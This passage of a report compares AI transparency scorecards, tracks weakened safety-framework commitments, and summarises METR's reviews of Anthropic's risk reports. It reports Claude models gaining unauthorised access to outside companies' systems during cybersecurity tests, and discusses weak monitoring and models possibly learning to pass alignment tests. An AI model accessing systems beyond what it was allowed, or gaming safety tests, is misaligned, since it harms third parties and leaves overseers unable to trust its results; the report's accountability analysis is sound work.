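Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. The frameworks also gained 173 new commitments. If these are counted as material changes, the share falls to just under half.

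Zhu also reports that 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. This finding is much less certain than the overall rate. On the lenient measure the figures are 33% and 30%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The gap therefore depends on how Zhu distinguished announced from partly announced changes, which is also the distinction coders disagreed on most.

#### How reliable the rates are

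Claude did the first round of coding, and Zhu then reviewed the disputed cases. Two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 changes. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material, but less on how well the developer had announced it. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to Cohen's kappa, was only about 0.6 for the second question, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. No other person coded the changes independently, and all the models came from one company.

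During the checks, the strict rate fell slightly, from 67% to 64%. The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, mainly because Zhu reclassified many silent changes as partly announced. The strict rate is 49% when counted by section, with a whole section treated as announced if the developer announced any change in it.

Even so, the finding that developers' summaries don't specify a large share of the changes is fairly solid. It doesn't show that developers meant to hide them, since the staff who write a changelog may describe the main themes and overlook individual sentences. An auditor who reads only the latest version would still not know that a promise used to be stronger.

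### Errors in published claims

Anthropic corrected several of its own safety claims in 2026. It published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Three days later, it clarified that it had red-teamed one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents, but *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts. The company noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks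 of AI models. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

In August, Anthropic also disclosed an 11-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier and that its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons is now less favourable.

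Errors like these don't affect a completeness score. A developer would earn the same point for reporting three incidents as for reporting the corrected count of four. All these examples come from Anthropic, but they aren't evidence that its claims are less accurate than other companies'. A company that publishes less, or shares less with outsiders, has fewer chances to find its mistakes and fewer claims to correct.

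### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports allow a rare comparison between what the public can read and what the developer knows. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight main claims about the risk from misaligned behaviour. For example, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about should cause little harm, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It rates the overall risk as low.

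*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's assessment, based on the internal version of Anthropic's report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

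The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. METR concluded from these that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public report has a long appendix on monitoring, including a section on its limitations, so a reviewer using a checklist would mark both subjects as covered. Someone who read the whole report could still have overestimated the monitoring.

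Models' abilities are growing quickly, so it matters whether a model is safe because of limited abilities or good safeguards. If it is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, its low risk rating is poor evidence about the next model.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's document, so they could test its reasoning but not its underlying data. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. Its feedback led METR to make minor edits but not to change any conclusion. The public still can't see the withheld examples and has to rely on METR's account of what they imply.

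METR had much more access for its next review, which covered the risk that AI could greatly accelerate AI research. Anthropic supplied a private version of its report and extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

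Outside reviewers don't always accept a developer's conclusions. Anthropic's previous report, from February 2026, rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this rating. An updated version of the review (2026) anticipated changes to Anthropic's report, so outside review may improve the public document as well as assess it.

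### Access for checking accuracy

Different claims need very different kinds of access:

| Published claim | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|
| A released model's score on a public test | The exact questions, prompts, settings and grading method, and access to the model |
| What a model can do without its safeguards | A version with the safeguards turned off |
| That monitoring catches misbehaviour | Records of what the monitors flagged and missed, and permission to test them |
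| The number of incidents | The full set of transcripts, or a sample the outsider chooses, and the search method |
| That a commitment is still in force | Every dated version of the framework, preferably with redlines |

Developers could make the first and last of these possible for everyone with little effort. The others involve customers' data, security or dangerous abilities, so they probably require a trusted reviewer.

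Reviewers may also need to question staff. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR followed up with written questions and interviews. These questions helped Anthropic discover internal miscommunications about how its training methods might make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor. Readers could not have discovered these miscommunications from the finished report. For METR's (2026) review of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic supplied five passages it had removed from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions.

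Even with access, outsiders can't check a safety claim that is too vague to test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies make few structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A good result on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on such tests. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence itself, so that people can argue about what it means. This is a strong argument against relying only on a reviewer's verdict, but reviewers still need to see evidence that would be dangerous to publish.

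Readers also need to know what a reviewer had to leave out. METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. Such a statement lets readers judge how far to trust a partly secret review. It can't help if the developer can veto publication, because readers may never learn that a blocked review existed.

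## Do different scorecards agree about the same company?

Scorecards can disagree widely about the same company. xAI earned 14 of 100 points in the 2025 Index and tied for last place, but Mamirov and colleagues put it at about 80% in their AI Transparency Atlas, level with Anthropic and Microsoft. Most of the gap seems to come from the Atlas's easier criteria and more generous marking. Its heavy weighting of safety explains almost none of the difference.

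### How the scorecards work

A newer scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index (unrelated to the Index), grades companies on six domains, including information sharing. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), also newer, includes a transparency score in a benchmark that helps German public bodies choose a language model.

| Scorecard | What it covers | Weights | Evidence | Who assigns the marks |
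|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Index, 2025 | 13 companies, mostly on one flagship model each | 100 indicators, one point each | Company reports, or documents the company has published | Two people |
| Atlas, 2025 | 50 models | 45% for safety evaluation and critical risks, 15% for data, 5% for hardware, software and energy | Web search results | Three language models, by majority vote |
| AI Safety Index, information sharing, 2026 | Nine companies | None fixed | Public material up to 3 June 2026 and a company survey | Experts, whose grades the institute averages |
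| MÖVE, 2026 | 39 models from 13 developers | 21 questions, up to two points each | Developers' websites, model cards and papers | Two people, with a language model as a check |

The Atlas has eight sections. Mamirov and colleagues describe 23 subsections, although their table lists 36 items. The training dataset is worth the most points (7), while cyber risk is worth 5 and energy use 1. For each item, a program searches the web through Perplexity, a commercial AI search service, and the three language models grade what it finds. Most developers score below 60%.

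The AI Safety Index has ten indicators on information sharing, none of which covers training data or compute. Two concern a model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives in a product) and the specification of its intended behaviour. Five concern voluntary cooperation, such as signing the EU's Code of Practice, answering the institute's own survey, or endorsing a statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The other three cover incident reporting, how openly leaders discuss extreme risks, and the company's stance on regulation. A company can therefore improve its grade without publishing anything more about its models. The graders weigh the indicators as they see fit, and the institute keeps each grader's grades confidential, so outsiders can't work out how a company got its result.

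Dalerci and colleagues took 20 of their 21 questions from the documentation form in the EU's Code of Practice and added one on whether the developer had signed the Code. A model earns one point for partial information and two for clear, verifiable information. None of the questions covers the results of safety tests.

The 39 models in MÖVE average 64%, well above the Index's average of 41. Much of the difference comes from ten questions on basics such as the model's version, architecture and licence. The models average 91% on these and 40% on the other eleven. The scorers also read two of the basic questions leniently. For example, any model whose weights were publicly available on Hugging Face got full marks for documenting access.

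### The Index and the AI Safety Index

Eight companies appear in both:

| Company | The Index, 2025 | Information sharing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | B+ |
| Google | 41 | B− |
| OpenAI | 35 | B− |
| DeepSeek | 32 | D− |
| Meta | 31 | D+ |
| Alibaba | 26 | D |
| Mistral | 18 | D− |
| xAI | 14 | D |

The two rankings are fairly similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.75 (1 would mean identical rankings). This is more agreement than one might expect, since the indicators overlap little and the evidence is about a year apart.

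DeepSeek is the main exception. It comes fourth of the eight in the Index but joint last in the AI Safety Index. Seven of its 32 Index points are for compute and basic information about the model, topics that the institute's indicators don't cover. The institute also found that DeepSeek publishes neither a system prompt nor a behaviour specification, and that only Anthropic publishes both. OpenAI publishes a specification, and xAI has released some system prompts.

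### Why xAI gets 14 points in one and 80% in the other

The Index and the Atlas don't cover the same xAI models, which accounts for some of the gap. The Index team scored Grok 3, which has no model card, while the Atlas also includes newer Grok models, which have short ones. On the online dashboard that Mamirov and colleagues maintain, Grok 4 has all 15 points for model data and Grok 3 has nine. But nine out of 15 is still high compared with Grok 3's result in the Index, where it earned none of the 17 points for data acquisition and data properties.

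Different weights can't explain the gap either. Among the topic scores that Wan and colleagues report, xAI's highest was 75%, for its model behaviour policy. A weighted average can't be higher than its highest component, so no weighting of these topics could raise xAI to 80%. Giving more weight to risks, or to measures in the model that reduce them, would lower xAI's score, because it earned none of the ten points for those topics.

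The Atlas's safety weights probably don't raise xAI's score. Grok 4 has 91% of the points outside the three safety sections. If its total is near 80%, it has only about 68% of the safety points, so a heavier weight on safety would lower its total further.

That leaves differences in the criteria and the marking. Three models appear in both the Index and the Atlas dashboard's sections on the model's basic details, inputs and outputs, data, and implementation. These four sections are worth 41 points in total and do not cover safety. The closest topics in the Index are data acquisition, data properties, compute and model information, which are worth 30 points in total.

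| Model | Atlas, four sections | The Index, four topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 95% | 17% |
| Llama 4 | 79% | 33% |
| Grok 3 | 74% | 3% |

The Atlas marks are far higher for all three, so the gap isn't peculiar to xAI. Google and Meta also change places.

Easy items account for part of this. Ten of the Atlas's 41 points are for facts that almost any developer announces, such as its own name, the release date, and the model's inputs and outputs. The Index gives at most one point for such basics. But even if Grok 3 got full marks on the easy items, it must have earned about two-thirds of the other 31 points, which cover harder matters such as architecture, training data and hardware.

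The results on training data are the hardest to reconcile. Grok 3's nine points must include at least one for describing the training dataset, because the other two items in that section are worth only eight together. Yet Stanford HAI reports that xAI shares no information about the data used to build its models.

The language models may have given credit for a vague sentence that human scorers would reject. They may also have relied on other people's accounts of Grok 3. Mamirov and colleagues describe no step that excludes such accounts, whereas the Index team accepted only what a company had published itself. Or xAI may have published more information after the Index team finished its search.

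Mamirov and colleagues don't compare their language models' marks with human ones, so the accuracy of those marks is unknown. In another project, Wan and colleagues needed experts to check what their AI search agent found. Dalerci and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark all 819 answers in MÖVE, and it disagreed with the human scorers on 27.4% of them. Dalerci and colleagues don't report how often the humans were wrong, or whether the model usually gave higher marks. Still, disagreement this common means that a score from language models alone needs a human check before anyone relies on it.

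The AI Safety Index also gives little support to a score of 80%. Its graders gave xAI a D− for risk assessment, and one described "gaping holes" in the company's tests. That grade reflects the quality of the testing as well as how much xAI disclosed, so it isn't directly comparable with the Atlas score.

### How weights can reverse a ranking

The weight a scorecard gives each topic matters much more when two companies disclose different things, as Anthropic and DeepSeek did in the 2025 Index. On three upstream topics (data acquisition, data properties and compute), Anthropic earned 25%, 0% and 0% of the points, an average of 8.3%. DeepSeek earned 17%, 20% and 44%, an average of 27%. On risks and the measures in the model to reduce them, Anthropic averaged 70% and DeepSeek 20%.

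Suppose that a scorecard covers only these topics and gives the upstream ones a share *w* of the total weight. The scores are then:

Anthropic = 8.3*w* + 70(1 − *w*)

DeepSeek = 27*w* + 20(1 − *w*)

DeepSeek leads only if the upstream topics carry more than about 73% of the weight. The two are equal when 50(1 − *w*) = 18.7*w*, where *w* is the upstream topics' share of the weight, which gives *w* = 50/68.7.

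The real scorecards fall on both sides of this line. The next table applies the balance of weights in each one to the same Index results:

| Weights | Upstream share | Anthropic | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| MÖVE (no questions on risk tests) | 100% | 8% | 27% |
| The Index (26 indicators against 10) | 72% | 25.5% | 25.1% |
| Equal | 50% | 39% | 24% |
| Atlas (20 points against 49) | 29% | 52% | 22% |

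With the Atlas's weights, Anthropic scores more than twice as high as DeepSeek, and with MÖVE's it scores less than a third as high, even though each company's disclosures are unchanged. The Index is almost exactly at the point where the two would tie, with 10 points for Anthropic and 9 for DeepSeek on these topics. The weights depend on what each team thinks readers most need to know.

Other rankings hardly depend on how the indicators are weighted. Anthropic earned 13 Index points that OpenAI did not, while OpenAI earned two that Anthropic did not, for its reward scheme for reporting flaws and its policy on keeping and deleting data. OpenAI would rank higher only if those two indicators had more weight than the other 13 combined. Anthropic also has the higher grade in the AI Safety Index.

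### Findings that survive a change of scorecard

**xAI discloses little.** Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) gave Grok-2 19.4 out of 100, the lowest score of the seven models it compared. The Index gave Grok 3 a score of 14, and the AI Safety Index gave xAI a D in 2026. These results cover several generations of models, so the choice of flagship model doesn't fully explain xAI's low score in the Index. The Atlas is the exception to these low marks, but its marks are the least well checked.

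**Developers disclose very little about compute and energy.** Models in MÖVE earned 11.5% of the points in this area, and 85% of them came with no information on the energy used in training. The Index average for compute was 26%. The Atlas can't really test this finding, because it ranks gaps by total points lost and energy is worth only one point per model. Its 50 models could lose at most 50 points on energy, but they lost 148 of a possible 200 on tests for deception, the largest gap in the Atlas.

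The evidence on training data is less consistent. Models in MÖVE earned 48% of the points for training and data, and only seven of the 39 fully documented how their developers selected the data. The Index averages were lower, at 31% for data acquisition and 15% for data properties. MÖVE's questions are mostly about methods, which developers seem more willing to describe than the size or contents of their data.

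**Signing the EU's Code of Practice makes little difference to scores.** Models from signatories average 27.6 of 42 points in MÖVE, compared with 26.3 for other models. Dalerci and colleagues attribute the lead almost entirely to better documentation of the models' uses. But signing the Code earns two points, and without them the signatories would average 25.6, slightly less than the others. Similarly, most of the signatories' lead in the Index disappeared once IBM was left out.

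Meta's position, by contrast, varies widely between scorecards. ARI ranked Llama 3.2 first, with 88.9 out of 100, and two versions of it tied for third place in MÖVE. Mamirov and colleagues also list Meta among the developers at about 80%. Yet Meta scored only 31 points in the Index and received a D+ in the AI Safety Index. The choice of model may explain part of the difference, because the Index scored Llama 4, for which Meta published no technical report.

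Google and OpenAI also do better in MÖVE than in the Index, partly because of which models each scorecard covers. Their best results in MÖVE, 31 of 42 points each, are for the open-weight models Gemma and GPT-OSS, while the Index scored the closed models Gemini 2.5 and o3. A public body that chose o3 because of OpenAI's result for GPT-OSS would get much less documentation than it expected.

IBM's leading score of 95 points, the most striking result in the Index, has hardly been tested, because neither MÖVE nor the AI Safety Index includes IBM. The top model in MÖVE, with 38 of 42 points, is Apertus 70B, which the Swiss AI Initiative designed with the EU's AI Act in mind. The Index leaves out non-profit and academic developers, so no scorecard covers both IBM and Apertus.

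## What are the objections to scoring transparency by checklist?

The most detailed critique of the Index came out in October 2023, the same month as the first edition. Many of its complaints about particular questions were justified, and the Index team has since acted on a good number of them. The more basic objection still stands, which is that the Index combines facts that matter to very different readers into a single total and gives no extra credit for claims that outsiders can check.

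*How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, 2023) argues that the Index mainly measures how well a company documents a commercial product and gives far too little credit for releasing a model and its data. Lambert wrote the critique with SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron, and EleutherAI, an open AI research group, hosts a corrected version.

### The BLOOM-Z case

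The critics' main example is BLOOM-Z, a version of the multilingual language model BLOOM. BigScience, an open research collaboration, built BLOOM partly to show that developers could train a large model transparently. The Index gave BLOOM-Z 53% in 2023, second only to Meta's Llama 2, but the critics rescored it at 85%.

The critics acknowledge that they are not neutral, since each of them worked on BLOOM or belongs to an institution that did. According to *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, two members of the Index team, Rishi Bommasani and Shayne Longpre, had also contributed to BLOOM.

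The critique's specific complaints explain only part of the gap between 53 and 85. The critics consider more than ten questions inapplicable to BLOOM-Z, and leaving out ten would raise its score to 59% (53 of 90). They also claim at least seven points for matters the model's licence covers, and adding seven would raise the score to 67% (60 of 90). The other 18 percentage points must come from further inapplicable questions or from facts the critics think the scorers overlooked.

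The team probably did overlook some facts. It marked BLOOM-Z as not disclosing who owned its training hardware, although a paper linked at the start of the model's documentation gives this information. The team probably missed the passage. The critics infer instead that it didn't count research papers, but it often cited the BLOOM paper when it scored BLOOM-Z. Eight of the ten developers contested their scores, but some errors evidently remained. The team switched to company reports in 2024 partly to avoid such misses.

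The critics also made two mistakes, which they later corrected. In the first version of their critique, Lambert and the others gave BLOOM-Z 87% and wrote that the Index didn't reward releasing weights, although it awarded a point for doing so.

The 2024 edition is a better test of whether the questions keep research projects from scoring well. StarCoder, which also came from an open collaboration, got the top score on the same indicators. An open project could score very well once its developers answered the questions themselves, though StarCoder also had the backing of two companies.

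### Scoring a model as if it were a service

A research project typically publishes a model once, under a licence, and has no customers to supervise. The 2023 indicators nevertheless covered how a developer justifies penalties against users, which market sectors its model affects, and how many people it affects. BigScience could hardly measure BLOOM-Z's effects once people had downloaded it, and the critics argue that Hugging Face would betray its users' trust if it tracked them to find out.

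Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?*, acknowledge that many indicators are easier to satisfy for a company that offers its model only through its own interface, because it can more readily share information about use. They reply that open developers scored higher anyway, taking three of the top four places and averaging 53% of the upstream points, against 9% for the others. Open developers were also slightly ahead downstream, by 49% to 43%.

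This shows that any bias was too small to reverse the order, but it could still have been large. OpenAI's GPT-4 finished only five points behind BLOOM-Z, even though OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and training method. The critics think an index for researchers would have given GPT-4 a zero.

The complaint about the licence is only partly convincing. BLOOM-Z's licence sets out what people may not do with the model, so BigScience has a good claim to the points for rules on use. But one of the disputed indicators concerns what the model itself should refuse to do, and a rule against using a model to write malware doesn't show whether the model will write it.

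The critics also object to counting long discussions of possible harm as transparency. They argue that a gun company doesn't become more transparent by handing out pamphlets on firearm injuries. The comparison works well against indicators that accept a list of risks, but not against those that require test results, which are more like a record of how often a particular gun misfires. In 2025, far more companies earned the point for listing risks than the point for reporting test results, so several did get credit for the kind of disclosure the critics object to.

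The team has since accepted much of the argument about services. Wan and colleagues scored only companies in 2025, and they describe the Index as designed specifically to measure the transparency of AI companies. This is fairer to research projects, which no longer lose points for having no customers. It also spares companies an embarrassing comparison with public and non-profit developers, which make some of the fullest disclosures.

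### Weights and training data

Critics counted three points out of 100 in the 2023 Index for what they see as the core of transparency: one for releasing the weights and two for access to the training data. The Index team replied that releasing weights helps a developer earn six points, including those for a change log and a policy on retiring old versions. The critics then found that GPT-4, whose weights are secret, had earned five of those six points, so the reply does little to weaken their objection.

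The 2025 list has hardly changed in this respect. A developer gets one point for releasing the weights, one if an outside organisation has access to the training data, and one if outsiders could recreate the data from the description. A broader count would add one point for code to train and run the model and three for the code and prompts needed to rerun its evaluations, for a total of seven.

The disagreement is partly about what "transparency" means. Lambert defines it as "openness in good faith", while the Index team treats openness as a separate matter. That distinction is useful, but it doesn't answer the critics' objection about verification. A closed developer gets the same credit for stating its model's size as a developer that releases its weights, even though only the second figure can be checked by anyone.

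The 2025 rule on reproducibility deals with this problem for test results. The team could extend it by marking whether an outsider could check each answer.

### Unfair questions and uneven weights

The critics singled out several questions as unfair or unwise, and the team has changed or dropped most of them:

| Subject in 2023 | Objection | What happened by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy use and carbon emissions | Developers that rent hardware may not have the figures | A developer can earn the point by naming who has them |
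| Government inquiries about the model | A developer that has had none scores 0 unless it states this | The indicator is gone |
| Tests of "trustworthiness" | Researchers had no agreed way to test it | The team merged the topic into risks |
| Methods for detecting the model's output | No method worked for text, so companies might oversell bad ones | The indicator remains |

OpenAI answered the question about detectors by admitting that its own detector had failed, so the critics' fear did not come true there.

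The critics also dispute how the team counts points. In 2023, a developer could earn separate points for describing a model's limitations, demonstrating them and having outsiders evaluate them. The critics see these as three levels of the same answer, so limitations count three times as much as a subject with only one question. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains that it splits subjects into several questions because a single yes-or-no question would give the same score to a developer that discloses a great deal and one that barely passes.

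When every indicator is worth one point, measuring a subject more finely also gives it more weight. A single question graded 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1 would distinguish the same four levels as three one-point indicators, with a third of the weight. However, scorers would have to agree on partial credit, and the raters in Bhat and colleagues' study couldn't agree on quality.

The critics also asked for error bars on the scores and a record of how much scores changed after companies objected. Wan and colleagues report the average change in 2025 but still give no margin of error for any company.

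### Gaming the score

The critics invoke Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Suppose Northfield lists ten risks and publishes exact results for four. It misses the 2025 point for risk results, which requires exact figures for most of the risks on the company's own list. Northfield could earn the point by deleting the other six risks from its list, but readers would then know less than before.

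Most companies, however, don't seem to be working hard to raise their Index scores. In 2025, the scores of most returning companies fell, and only half as many companies wrote reports.

EleutherAI's version also calls the Index "mostly pay-to-win", because a rich company can hire people to write something about every indicator. Independent researchers and new companies can't, so a widely adopted checklist would favour established firms. The Index team also warned in 2023 that companies with larger legal teams or more documentation staff would probably score better.

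The 2025 results support this objection only in part. The start-ups Writer and AI21 Labs scored far higher than Amazon, Google and Meta, which can afford staff to write disclosures. But Wan and colleagues note that the large members of the Frontier Model Forum often spend their greater resources on detailed policies, which earn downstream points, while guarding information about how they build their models.

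Effort clearly matters, since developers raised their scores by responding to the draft versions. A small company can put in as many hours as a large one, but they take up a larger share of its staff time.

#### IBM's 95 points

Whether readers learned anything from a company's answers is a better test of gaming than whether the answers follow a set format. Nearly all of IBM's answers follow the format of the team's examples, which makes it the obvious company to suspect. But the team supplied those examples to show companies what a good answer looked like, and uniform answers are easier to compare.

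IBM earned at least seven points by explaining why it couldn't or needn't supply the information, and four more for usage data that it admitted had gaps. Without those 11 points, IBM would still have 84, 12 more than Writer.

Most of IBM's score therefore doesn't depend on such answers, and its disclosures about suppliers, energy and cost were far more specific than most rivals'. On this evidence, IBM's result is mainly a success for the Index. The score still overstates how much a cautious reader would learn, because IBM's list of risks has gaps and its figures for training time and hardware don't match.

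### Conflicts of interest

The two Stanford centres behind the Index have partnerships with IBM and Google. Wan and colleagues disclose the partnerships and say they had no effect on the methods or results. The scores don't suggest that partners got special treatment, since Google received only 41 points. Outsiders can also read and assess the reason for each score.

Several members of the team have declared personal ties to AI companies, and they say that they took a deliberately broad view of what to declare:

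- Kevin Klyman started a job at Google in October 2025. According to the declaration, the team had already finalised the scores, and Bommasani independently reviewed Klyman's work.
- Percy Liang co-founded the company Together AI in 2022 and was a consultant at Microsoft until May 2023.
- Shayne Longpre interned at Google in 2022 and 2024, and contributed to Cohere's non-profit research organisation when the team scored Cohere in 2023.
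- Sayash Kapoor worked at Meta until December 2020.

None of this shows that a score is wrong. Klyman's move is the most sensitive case, because it came so soon after the scoring.

Lambert, one of the Index's sharpest critics in the 2023 dispute, describes its authors as close colleagues. By Lambert's account, Longpre privately acknowledged flaws in the method but preferred doing something about transparency to doing nothing. The team later had Lambert review the 2025 indicators before companies saw them.

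### Transparency as a means to accountability

The critics' broadest objection is that transparency is valuable only as a way to achieve other things, such as accountability, so a total score means little if it ignores which harms each disclosure might help prevent. The Index team had conceded part of this in its first paper, citing danah boyd and an article by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, *Seeing without knowing* (2018), for the point that organisations often don't change bad practices without public pressure or government scrutiny. The critics complain that the team acknowledged the problem but ignored it when designing the Index.

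Bommasani and colleagues answer that a public ranking helps to create the pressure. They expect scores to draw the attention of journalists, customers, investors and policymakers, and to help employees who argue for disclosure inside their companies. They cite two precedents. One is an index of 26 large technology companies' policies on privacy and free expression. After reading internal documents and interviewing representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, a researcher named Kogen concluded that the index clearly had influence.

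The other precedent is a study of face recognition, in which researchers published the error rates of three companies' systems for different groups of people. A year later they tested those systems again, along with two others. The gaps between groups had shrunk considerably in the original three, while the gaps in the two others were about as large as those first found in the original three. This is good evidence that public measurement can change a product. But the researchers published how badly the systems performed, whereas a company can gain points in the Index without changing its conduct.

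The clearest effects of the Index so far are on disclosure. Companies published new information in 2024, and some set up internal processes to prepare their reports. Wan and colleagues also credit the Index with influencing the EU's AI Act and a transparency bill in the US Congress. These are steps towards accountability, which also requires someone to use the information.

Another worry is that technology companies use transparency to redirect attention from deeper questions about their power and conduct, as the legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute argued in 2021. This practice is often called transparency-washing. The critics think the Index makes it easier by giving companies a list of things to publish. They note that a company could have scored 82 in 2023 by copying everything that at least one competitor already did.

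Most of the companies contacted for the Index in 2025 wrote no report, though, and companies under public scrutiny should have been eager to take part if it offered easy cover. The danger of giving companies cover is probably greater for a law than for a ranking, because complying with a law gives a company a stronger claim to have done its duty. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* that calling rules that require companies to label AI-generated content "transparency legislation" could give the impression that governments have solved the problem, when labels address only a small part of it.

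### What different readers need

The survey by Smith and colleagues is also some of the best evidence on whether one standard can serve everyone. Between October 2025 and April 2026, they surveyed 400 people in three groups: users of generative AI, builders (people who develop AI or put it into products), and policymakers. Respondents rated the importance of 13 kinds of transparency, from cited sources to independent audits, and reported whether an AI tool they used offered each one.

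| | Users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 250 | 94 | 56 |
| Aware of model cards | 32% | 76% | 70% |
| Aware of system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |
| Say current practice reflects their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Average gap between importance and availability | 35 points | 17 points | 22 points |

The gap is the average importance rating, on a scale from 0 to 100, minus the percentage who said the feature was available. (The paper also gives slightly higher gaps of 19 for builders and 23 for policymakers.) All three groups rated the features about equally important, so the gaps differ almost entirely because the groups differed in how available they thought the features were.

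Most ordinary users therefore don't know about the documents that the Index and other scorecards examine. Even users who knew of system cards rated their usefulness at 69 out of 100, compared with 80 among builders. Users most wanted to know whether an answer was accurate and what happened to their personal data. Their largest reported gap, 55 points, was for an indication of how confident the system is in its answer, and few of the Index's 100 indicators would help with that.

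The information people need also depends on their task. When users chose their three most useful features, 12% included limits on what the system should be used for in a low-stakes example, compared with 44% in a question about health. The share of builders who picked at least one item about the system or the company behind it, such as training data or audits, rose from 56% to 77% when they had to choose between models. Choosing a model is much closer to the task the Index can help with.

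The survey measures perceptions, so a gap can mean that the information doesn't exist or that respondents haven't found it. Nearly a quarter of them couldn't say whether their tool had public documentation. The researchers recruited policymakers mainly through personal contacts, and 56 people are too few to represent the profession, but the difference in awareness is too large to dismiss.

Smith and colleagues warn against using their results to justify less documentation. Users can benefit from a system card they never read if a journalist or their employer reads it for them. The results better support presenting the same facts in other forms. They are also a reason not to treat a high Index score as proof that a company has told its users what they need to know.

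Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, make a similar argument about professional readers. Investors want to know about financial risks, governments about effects on society, and civil society groups about effects on people's rights. Allison-Hope and Wallace recommend a test from financial reporting called materiality, under which a company should disclose a fact if omitting or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence its readers' decisions. A benchmark result may be material to a customer but mean little to an investor. Partnership on AI, a responsible AI non-profit where Wallace works and Allison-Hope is a consultant, published draft recommendations in 2026 to help companies apply materiality in their financial and other public reports.

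The Index gives the same one point for the size of the training data as for the existence of a change log, a weakness that materiality addresses. But materiality lets the company decide what its readers would find important, and a company with something to hide may leave it out. The Index team fixed the questions in advance to prevent this.

Allison-Hope and Wallace also want companies to report on standard topics in the same way every year, which requires something like a checklist. Their objection applies mainly to using one list, with one total, for every reader. The team already publishes each company's result on every indicator, so it could produce separate totals for deployers, researchers and investors without collecting new information.
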